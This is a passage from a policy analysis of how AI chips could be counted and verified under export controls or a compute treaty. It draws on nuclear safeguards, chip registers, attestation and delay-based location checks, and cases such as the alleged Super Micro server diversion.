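Estimates of the number of dies vary. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) put it at nearly 3 million. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which contain one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which contain two. The higher estimates look more likely, since "more than 2 million" does not contradict them. If each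 die is worth a third of an H100, 2.9 million dies come to about 1,000 SQs.

A perfect die count would not have revealed this. TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had started, how many dies had passed and how many it had shipped to Sophgo. Every term in the balance, including the scrap, could have been correct, because the false information was about who the customer was. Inspectors would have needed to visit Sophgo and ask to see the dies or the products that contained them.

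#### What a memory count might have shown

Huawei also needed memory stacks, four for each 910B and eight for each 910C, so 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 11.4 million from Samsung before export controls cut off the supply, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate in Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. The close match may be partly luck, because Huawei was not the only Chinese buyer and SemiAnalysis produced both estimates. Even so, anyone comparing China's memory purchases with its declared production of AI chips would have had good reason to ask questions.

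The questions might have come too late to stop the die shipments, since Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in December 2024 alone, after TSMC had already cut off Sophgo. But they could have limited what Huawei did with its stockpile. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that the stored dies supplied Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025, and that memory became the main shortage. Epoch AI also considers memory the key bottleneck.

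#### Checking the customer and the design

The United States responded by making factories check more closely what they are making and for whom. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the companies involved can show otherwise. One way to do so is to have an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

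This would probably have caught the Sophgo order, because the dies were too powerful to pass and no approved company packaged them. It still left openings for companies with hidden owners. In June 2026 two senators asked the government to stop TSMC and similar manufacturers from making AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026).

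A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Factories also can no longer rely on the customer's own description of a chip's performance. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, 2026). One drawback of this approach is that the pause may also delay chips for phones, televisions and cars.

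### Where should the count begin?

Full IAEA safeguards start after the uranium ore stage, but countries still have to report some trade in less refined material. Under the Additional Protocol, they also provide information about mines.

Tracking blank wafers, which are to chips what uranium ore is to nuclear fuel, would take a lot of work and reveal little about AI. Three other starting points are more plausible, and they differ in how much access inspectors would need and what tracking from there would miss.

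**The printed wafer.** A wafer becomes an AI wafer when a machine first exposes it through the mask for an AI chip. Starting the count here would cover every later theft, but inspectors would need access to records from the most secretive part of the factory. They could limit the intrusion by asking only for wafer numbers, mask numbers and dates, which reveal how much a company produces but not how it makes its chips.

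The **tested die** is the first stage at which anyone knows how many chips will work. Whether the count begins just before or just after the test matters a great deal, because inspectors who start counting afterwards never see the rejects and have to accept the factory's word about scrap.

Packaged chips are the easiest to count, and the memory check applies to them directly. But the factory can send bare dies to a packaging plant that inspectors don't know about. A count that began with packaged chips would have missed Huawei's stockpile of dies until somebody packaged them.

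Most proposals include some form of production tracking. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring fabrication plants as one way to establish where chips are initially. Koopmanschap and Barten would track each chip from fabrication to installation and halt production at any factory where that is impossible. Of the eight proposals they compare, six include production tracking but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without inspections, tracking would depend on scrap figures that nobody outside the company had checked.

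The best arrangement is probably a light count of wafers from the first AI exposure, followed by full accounting from electrical test onward. The wafer count would reveal a missing box, and the die balance would account for scrap. Inspectors would also have some time to react, because at normal commercial speed a stolen wafer needs another 9 to 12 weeks of testing and packaging before its chips can run, while a stolen packaged chip can be used almost at once. The IAEA allows more time for plutonium in spent fuel than for separated plutonium for the same reason.

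A regime would also need exemptions, or it would have to follow every phone chip. The IAEA can exempt tiny amounts of nuclear material, such as a gram or less of plutonium in a measuring instrument, but the exemption ends if someone processes or stores the material with safeguarded material. A similar rule could exempt small dies until a packaging plant combines them into one large chip. The American limit of 30 billion transistors already works this way, because it applies to the total in the finished package.

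## Can finished chips be counted by serial number?

A finished AI chip is more like a nuclear fuel assembly than anything earlier in the production chain is. It is a separate object that sells for tens of thousands of dollars and usually already has a serial number from the manufacturer. Inspectors could therefore use item accountancy, which means keeping a register of every chip and visiting the listed sites to check that the chips are there.

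No register of finished chips by serial number exists yet. The closest thing is the paperwork behind American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes its limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use licence applications and export filings to add up the chips that exporters have sent abroad, but it can't tell how many are at a particular site today. Data centres with advance approval from BIS are the exception, because they have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

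### What a register would record

Under Belfield's proposal, chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to the register, so that each chip could be tracked from the factory to the data centre and eventually to its destruction. A minimal version would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Most of the chip industry would be unaffected, because state-of-the-art AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, as estimated by Belfield and several co-authors. A later phase would add random company audits and a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip.

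Baker describes a treaty under which each state would tell an international organisation where its cutting-edge AI chips are and give each chip's technical specifications and unique identifier. Data-centre-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker presents the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, not to recommend it as policy.

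The proposals differ most in who has to agree. Belfield's proposal builds on export controls, so the countries that make the chips could start without China and refuse to sell to anyone who stayed out. Baker's requires each state to accept inspectors on its territory, which is harder to negotiate but would also cover chips that a state makes for itself. The rule about locations is also useful because any chip found in an ordinary warehouse or office would be a violation, whoever owned it.

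A register of six companies is probably too small. It would stop tracking many chips at their first sale, because Nvidia's chips also reach customers through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, a few large distributors and, according to Avellar and Grunewald, a diffuse network of small resellers around the world. It would also omit chips from AMD and Huawei. As with lithography machines, both seller and buyer should report every sale, so that a seller could not simply invent a customer.

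#### Entering a chip

The packaging plant is the natural place to register chips, because inspectors can compare the number of chips registered with the number of dies and memory stacks the plant used. Baker also suggests permanent monitoring at the gates of chip factories to catch undeclared shipments.

There is a Cold War precedent for this. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts how, under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But AI chips are easier to hide in a vehicle than missiles are. A thousand would fit in a van, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to open boxes.

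#### Removing one

Chips also fail, so a register needs a way to remove them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate in other fleets could be quite different.

At the same rate, the owner of 100,000 chips would write off 450 a year. If the owner reported 550 instead, the extra hundred could be working chips, and no inspector would find a failure rate of 0.55 per cent suspicious. A hundred H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten months. Scrap from the chip factory poses the same problem, and the remedy is similar. The owner would have to hand over every failed chip or keep it under seal until inspectors came.

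Baker proposes that inspectors, backed up by cameras, attend the destruction of chips at the end of their lives. An alternative would be to store old chips until they are obsolete or no longer work. That seems unwise under a limit on training compute, because better algorithms would make even an old H100 more useful for a banned project each year.

### How many chips inspectors would check

In the site visit Baker outlines, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the site's list, get access to those chips from the operator, and check that the right chips are there. An operator might avoid showing a chip by claiming to have shipped it away the day before, so sites would have to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives.

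The sampling formula for fuel assemblies applies to chips without changes. The table below is for a 90 per cent chance of detection in a country that declares 100,000 chips in servers of eight.

| Missing chips that matter | Chips to check | Servers to open, out of 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 230 | 228 |
| 320 | 720 | 700 |
| 79 | 2,900 | 2,600 |
| 16 | 13,400 | 8,500 |

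Inspectors could easily detect 1,000 missing chips. To detect 16, the size of group that Scher and colleagues would allow without monitoring, they would need to check about one chip in seven. A random sample of that size would be spread over two thirds of the servers, and inspectors would have to find and open each of those servers. Checking all eight chips in each one takes little extra time and catches an operator who removes one chip from each of many servers, but it doesn't improve detection if the operator replaces whole servers.

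As with nuclear material, these numbers hold only if the list is complete, the selection is random, and the test detects every substitute. The operator must also not learn which identifiers were chosen until it is too late to bring in chips from elsewhere.

The quality of the test affects the result directly. If it recognises a substitute with probability p, the required sample becomes

n = N(1 − b^(1/D)) ÷ p

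If a test recognises only half of the substitutes, inspectors would have to check 460 chips instead of 230. If it recognises only a tenth and 16 chips have been substituted, they could not reach a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Even testing all 100,000 chips would give them only an 81 per cent chance.

The formula also overstates how well weak tests work, because it treats each failure to detect a replica as independent. Someone who makes one convincing replica can make a thousand the same way, so a test that misses the first will probably miss them all, however large the sample.

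### Replica servers in a warehouse

Prosecutors in New York allege that three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, were involved in this kind of substitution. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the charges, which concern servers with restricted Nvidia chips that allegedly went to China without a licence.

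The servers allegedly went through a company in Southeast Asia that bought about 2.5 billion dollars' worth in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least 510 million dollars' worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At a rough assumed price of 300,000 dollars per eight-chip server, that would be about 13,600 chips. With a training limit of 10^24 FLOP and monthly checks, those chips would amount to 14 significant quantities (SQs) in a few weeks.

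According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. Some were placed in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro's own compliance staff in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and a broker unpacking some of the same replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes.

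*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises claims that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for all its purchases. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

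Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has argued that the men deceived the company too.

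#### The same trick with fuel assemblies

The training module by Geist treats replacing items with dummies as the only way to divert material from a site where everything is in separate items. This is why nuclear inspectors at such sites count every item and also measure some of them.

Checking stickers involves no such measurement, so inspectors learn only what somebody printed on the label. A larger sample would not have helped in the warehouse. If every server on display was a replica, D equaled N, and one working test on one server would have exposed the scheme.

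#### What a power-on check adds

After the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommended that inspectors examine labels for tampering, check the people they meet against a list of names submitted in advance, and test whether the equipment works. Switching on a server would expose a hollow replica but might not reveal that a server contains cheaper chips, since software can report a false model name or serial number.

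A cryptographic identity check, known as attestation, is much harder to fool. Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key, and the register would hold the matching public key from the manufacturer. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. The number is different every time, so a recording of an earlier answer is useless. A forger would have to extract the secret key from the original chip to make a replica that passed.

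Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers as a quick screen and using attestation to confirm the result. This would be better than the nuclear equivalent in one respect, because attestation shows that a particular chip has responded, while a basic radiation check shows only that some uranium is present.

But the chip that signs the random number may not be the one in front of the inspector. A server in the warehouse could forward the number over the internet to the real chip in another country and return its signature. Inspectors on site can prevent this by disconnecting the server from everything except their own equipment. Remote inspectors would have to rely on how quickly the signature arrives.

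Attestation also needs electricity. The servers in the Super Micro case were supposedly in storage, and a large AI server can draw around ten kilowatts, more than an ordinary socket supplies. Inspectors could take a few servers to a place with enough power, or bring a generator. A broken chip can't sign anything, which is another reason to collect failed chips instead of accepting reports about them.

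The method depends on the manufacturer's honesty, because a chipmaker that put the same key into two chips could register one and hide the other. American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's keys, and Chinese inspectors Nvidia's, unless both groups could watch the keys being created at the packaging plants.

### Asking the owner to send a chip back

Inspectors could avoid travelling if owners sent in their chips to be checked. Under a proposal that Avellar and Grunewald take up from earlier work, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and return it. If a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or didn't arrive, BIS would investigate or send inspectors.

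The deadline is short so that an owner would struggle to retrieve the chip from another country in time. Owners would have to use an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to hide where the parcel was sent from. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock so that servers would not have to run with chips missing. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a false serial number or a replica. To limit the cost, the scheme could begin in places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

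Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and argue from the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent that it would be a small burden. Data centres already replace failed chips, and the returns would add only a small fraction to that work.

The number of chips BIS would have to request depends on how many missing chips it wants to be able to detect and how often it checks. An owner of 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year anyway. To have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing, BIS would have to request the return of 230. Doing this once a year would require about half as many returns as the owner's normal replacements, but doing it monthly would require 2,760 a year, six times as many. To have the same chance of noticing 16 missing chips, BIS would have to request 13,400 in a single round.

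Smuggling is much easier to detect, because a front company typically sends away most of the chips it buys. If 90 per cent of a buyer's chips have gone to China, one random request has a 90 per cent chance of picking a missing chip, and two requests have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one. Random returns therefore look like a good way to test suspicious buyers, but a poor way to find a small loss from a huge fleet in which most chips are accounted for.

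A smuggler who still controlled the chips might be able to return a few in time for an inspection, since southern China is only a few hours from Singapore by air. But this would get expensive if BIS often asked to see chips, and each trip would mean removing a chip from a working cluster. The smuggler could also claim that a chip had failed, unless the rules required owners to hand over failed chips too.

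The method would need changes before rival states could use it. China would be unlikely to post chips from its most important data centres to an American embassy. An international office in each country could receive them instead, with staff from both sides present.

### Who could demand the list?

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. For each, Krawec looks for an equivalent for AI models or computing hardware, then asks how technically difficult it would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start.

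One of these tools is the stock list a nuclear site draws up when it takes inventory. The AI version would be a "Hardware Inventory Report" from each data centre, covering AI chips, ordinary processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Like a state's reports to the IAEA, it would be confidential, which might make companies more willing to take part.

Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low, because it needs a central body that can compel companies to report, and none exists. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by AI developers as medium, since some companies already publish information about their models. A public database of open-source information is rated high because researchers could build it without permission.

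The low rating reflects political difficulties, since data centres already know what equipment they have. It also applies to an international system, but a single government can demand inventories from companies that depend on its goods, as the United States already does with the data centres that BIS has approved. Avellar and Grunewald chose methods that the United States could introduce in about a year, although a full registry would still need help from foreign governments to cover resales.

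A shorter list might be easier to negotiate, because the full inventory could reveal how a company designs its data centres. Inspectors who want to count chips don't need to know about every cooling unit. The identifier, model and location of each AI chip would be enough for sampling. The rest of the inventory would be more useful for checking whether the chips could work together as a cluster.

### The inspectors' workload

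The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An AI inspectorate that made as many visits could go to 250 data centres every month, or 750 every quarter. Baker used a similar figure for the IAEA and found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide in 2023, only some of which held cutting-edge AI chips. The number of large data centres has presumably grown since, but visiting the largest ones every quarter would still take roughly as much work as the IAEA's inspections.

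The number of chips to check depends mainly on the training limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Suppose each is equivalent to an H100, the limit is 10^24 FLOP and checks are monthly. Then 960 missing chips would be enough to reach the limit between checks, and inspectors would need to sample about 48,000 chips a month, or some 580,000 a year, for a 90 per cent chance of detection each month. Splitting the work between countries doesn't change the total, because the sample grows in proportion to the number of chips.

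Less frequent visits don't change the number of checks much either. With one inspection a year, only 79 missing chips would be enough for a banned run, so the inspectors would need to check a sample of about 580,000 at once. They would save on travel, but they might discover a violation almost a year too late. Frequent small samples are therefore better if the inspectors can afford the trips.

For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines around 140,000 items a year, assuming an average of 250 at each site where it takes an inventory, and also verifies 25,000 seals. The chip inspectors would have three or four times as much to check. If each inspector could check 50 chips a day, the work would take 11,600 working days, or 116 inspectors who each spent 100 days a year on site.

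Baker estimated 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year, but under very different assumptions. That estimate assumes that the world has 2.5 billion chips and that a violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Scher and colleagues worry about AI systems that would need far fewer chips. Under their limit, 2.5 billion chips would require about 72 million checks a year.

| Training limit | Checks a year for 20.2 million chips |
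|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 580 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 58,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 580,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP, lowered sixfold after a year | 3.5 million |

The checks also interrupt the data centre's work. Baker assumes, very cautiously, that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. At 580,000 checks a year, that would waste about 0.8 per cent of the world's AI computing time, and the owners would surely object. If a check stopped one server of eight chips for an hour, the loss would be about 0.003 per cent. A fast test that operators can run between jobs would therefore make inspections more acceptable than a smaller sample would.

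Recruiting inspectors could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn 500,000 to 3 million. An inspectorate that had to judge whether a model was dangerous would compete for those engineers. Counting chips is simpler, and technicians could learn to open a server, read a serial number and run an identity check.

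## Can chips be followed between inspections?

Checking a chip's identity shows only where it was on the day of the visit. Nuclear inspectors use seals, cameras and remote data to maintain continuity of knowledge about material between visits. For chips, the main benefit would be faster detection. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and governments need two weeks to respond to an alarm. With monthly visits, a diverter could have up to 44 days before anyone intervened, and about 660 H100s would be enough for a banned run. If inspectors learned of missing chips within a day, the diverter would have 15 days and would need about 1,900 H100s.

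### Seals and cameras in a data centre

Seals suit objects that nobody needs to open. A light-water reactor's vessel normally stays closed for a year or so, but technicians open servers whenever a part fails. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the owner of 100,000 chips would replace about nine a week. Each replacement would break the seal on one server, and inspectors would have to verify that server again. Failed fans, memory and network cards would break more seals, but most servers would probably stay closed between monthly visits. Sealing whole cabinets of 72 chips would take fewer seals, but chip replacements would open more than a quarter of the cabinets in a year.

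The number of seals is a bigger problem. The IAEA verifies about 25,000 seals a year, while sealing the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in servers of eight would take 2.5 million. Seals therefore make most sense for chips that are not in use, such as spares, failed chips waiting for an inspector, and chips being shipped to a buyer in crates. Chipmakers have some experience with crates. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice, which was expensive and open to abuse, in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate.

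American investigators have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought were likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker follows the box, so it stops being useful once someone finds it or repacks the contents, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case.

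Cameras are less useful for chips than for nuclear fuel. Cameras above a spent-fuel pond only have to detect a massive shielded cask, but a chip fits in a rucksack, and technicians carry bags and tools in and out of data centres every day. Avellar and Grunewald mention a nuclear system that might help. It uses laser scanners and cameras to create a virtual fence around an object and detect anything that crosses it.

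Avellar and Grunewald also worry about fake video, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre. They suggest using cameras that sign their footage with a built-in key and stand within view of one another. Where fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor could direct an employee carrying a camera and ask for something unexpected, such as holding up a code. They rate both methods as only moderately effective. The IAEA's tamper-proof cameras are not on sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the best commercial substitute they found records its time and location.

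Seals and cameras also cannot show who owns a chip, which may change hands several times before it reaches a user. Under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens to a chip after a distributor or reseller sells it, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert it. The reseller is still liable, but American officials may need a foreign government's help to see the reseller's records.

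### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

Attestation also works over a network if the chip is switched on, and inspectors can time the reply to check roughly where the chip is.

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer, checks the signature and converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

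The conversion is

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

*AI Compute Governance*, a forum post on the method, gives the speed of light as 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km through fibre to the chip and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away.

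The chip is usually much closer, because signing the number and passing through network equipment also take time. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* explains, for computer networks in general, that someone can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. Forwarding the challenge to a chip in another country only adds to the delay. Inspectors can also repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since a busy network can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light.

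Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler with very fast private connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere else if the system estimates location from typical internet delays. The safest approach is to assume that the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, although this gives a looser limit on where the chip could be.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in space |
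|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

How useful this is depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds is not on Hainan, even under the stricter assumption. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, which leaves little time for signing and network equipment.

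Satellite positioning is more precise than delay checks, but its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easier to fake, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Delay checks also don't need access to the data the chip is processing.

### What delay checks miss

A chip has to be on and connected to answer a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald point out that delay checks therefore cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. Much of the smuggling takes place at this stage, so seals and trackers would have to cover it.

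A chip's failure to respond can still be informative if the rules set a deadline. If the rules had required each chip in the Super Micro case to respond from the buyer's data centre within, say, 60 days of delivery, thousands of missing responses would have raised suspicion.

Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as repairs, power cuts or lack of work. If 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 chips is off at any time, 1,000 chips will not respond, which is slightly more than one significant quantity (SQ) with monthly checks. An agreement would need to limit how long a chip could go without responding before its owner had to show it to an inspector. It could also require owners to put chips under seal before switching them off for longer than that limit.

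A fast and correctly signed reply can also be false if somebody has stolen the chip's key. A small computer near the Singapore landmark could then answer for a chip running in Shenzhen. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the die and that extracting it would take highly specialised tools. A government could have such tools, though a smuggling ring might not. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a chip by measurable features of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small tests.

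Inspectors also have to trust the landmarks, since anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. Nvidia runs the servers for its own system, an arrangement the US government may accept but China would not. Under a treaty, each side could run its own landmarks and accept a location only if both sets of measurements supported it.

The method's limited precision matters more for a treaty than for export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is still in a declared data centre or has moved to a secret one across town. A country using its own chips to break a treaty would have no reason to send them abroad, so delay checks would be a poor way to catch it.

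### Comparing delay checks with inspections

CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and delay checks. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and delay checks currently meet all four criteria. Feldgoise explained the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026).

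Avellar and Grunewald rate mail-in inspections highly, but CSET considers only its two preferred methods secure enough. They may disagree because they apply different standards. Avellar and Grunewald think a method is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could still get round it.

CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios for its two remaining methods, calculating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. With so many scenarios, the ranking is unlikely to depend on one doubtful number. But every scenario uses the same model, so all the results would be wrong if that model left out something important, such as a cheap way to steal keys.

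A rough calculation suggests that delay checks can cover far more chips than physical inspections for a similar sum. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the chip software at less than 1 million dollars, plus 2.5 to 12.5 million a year for landmarks. The yearly figure corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at 25,000 dollars each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Spread over 20.2 million chips, that is less than a dollar per chip a year. The 116 inspectors needed for 580,000 physical checks a year would cost about 9 to 15 million dollars at nuclear inspectors' salaries, excluding travel. They would examine about 3 per cent of the chips each year, while landmarks could test every connected chip each day.

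Even these costs may be overestimates. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that setting up a software system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The lower figure presumably reflects fewer landmarks or rented ones. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers.

CSET recommends delay checks supplemented by a small number of physical inspections. The inspections would be particularly useful for following up suspicious results, since a late or missing reply proves nothing by itself. The IAEA treats a broken seal or a failed camera similarly. A treaty would have to rely more on inspections, because chips can be moved within a country.

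### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. By July, lawmakers were trying to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other export-control measures, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed. The Act will probably become law, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, but leaders had yet to release the final text.

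The Act might not lead to delay checks. Rehman notes that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose from about four kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits, and gives it up to a year to impose one. The original deadline was 180 days. Rehman also objects that the audits only have to be "periodic", whereas nuclear inspections work partly because operators can't predict them. This objection seems right, since an owner who knows the date of an audit can bring chips back for it. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations.

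The company would have to tell the department if a chip turned up somewhere other than its licensed location, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. This duty could matter more than the choice of mechanism, because it would give officials a list of discrepancies to investigate.

Opponents fear that tracking could lead to remote control. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require any mechanism that would hinder a chip's functions. Foreign buyers may still worry, and Nvidia has argued that such distrust could drive customers away.

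The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

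Nvidia's products support Foster's account. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines server data with signal delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. It already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*), about 0.5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. The requirement has no announced start date and does not cover the distributors and resellers through whom many smuggled chips pass.

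### How many chips go missing

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip were equivalent to an H100, they would amount to about 470 SQs under a training limit of 10^24 FLOP and monthly checks.

Nobody has counted smuggled chips directly. Court cases and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used statistical models to estimate the total, including schemes nobody has found. Feldgoise stresses that the estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling remains hidden. If half does, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90 per cent does, it is ten times as large. An earlier CNAS estimate for 2024 had a central figure of 100,000 chips and a range from tens of thousands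 to one million.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, instead looked for individual transactions in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, worth 1.7 million dollars |
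| Shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about 13.4 million dollars |
| Imports by Megaspeed, a Singapore company | 2022 to 2025 | 4.6 billion dollars of Nvidia hardware |

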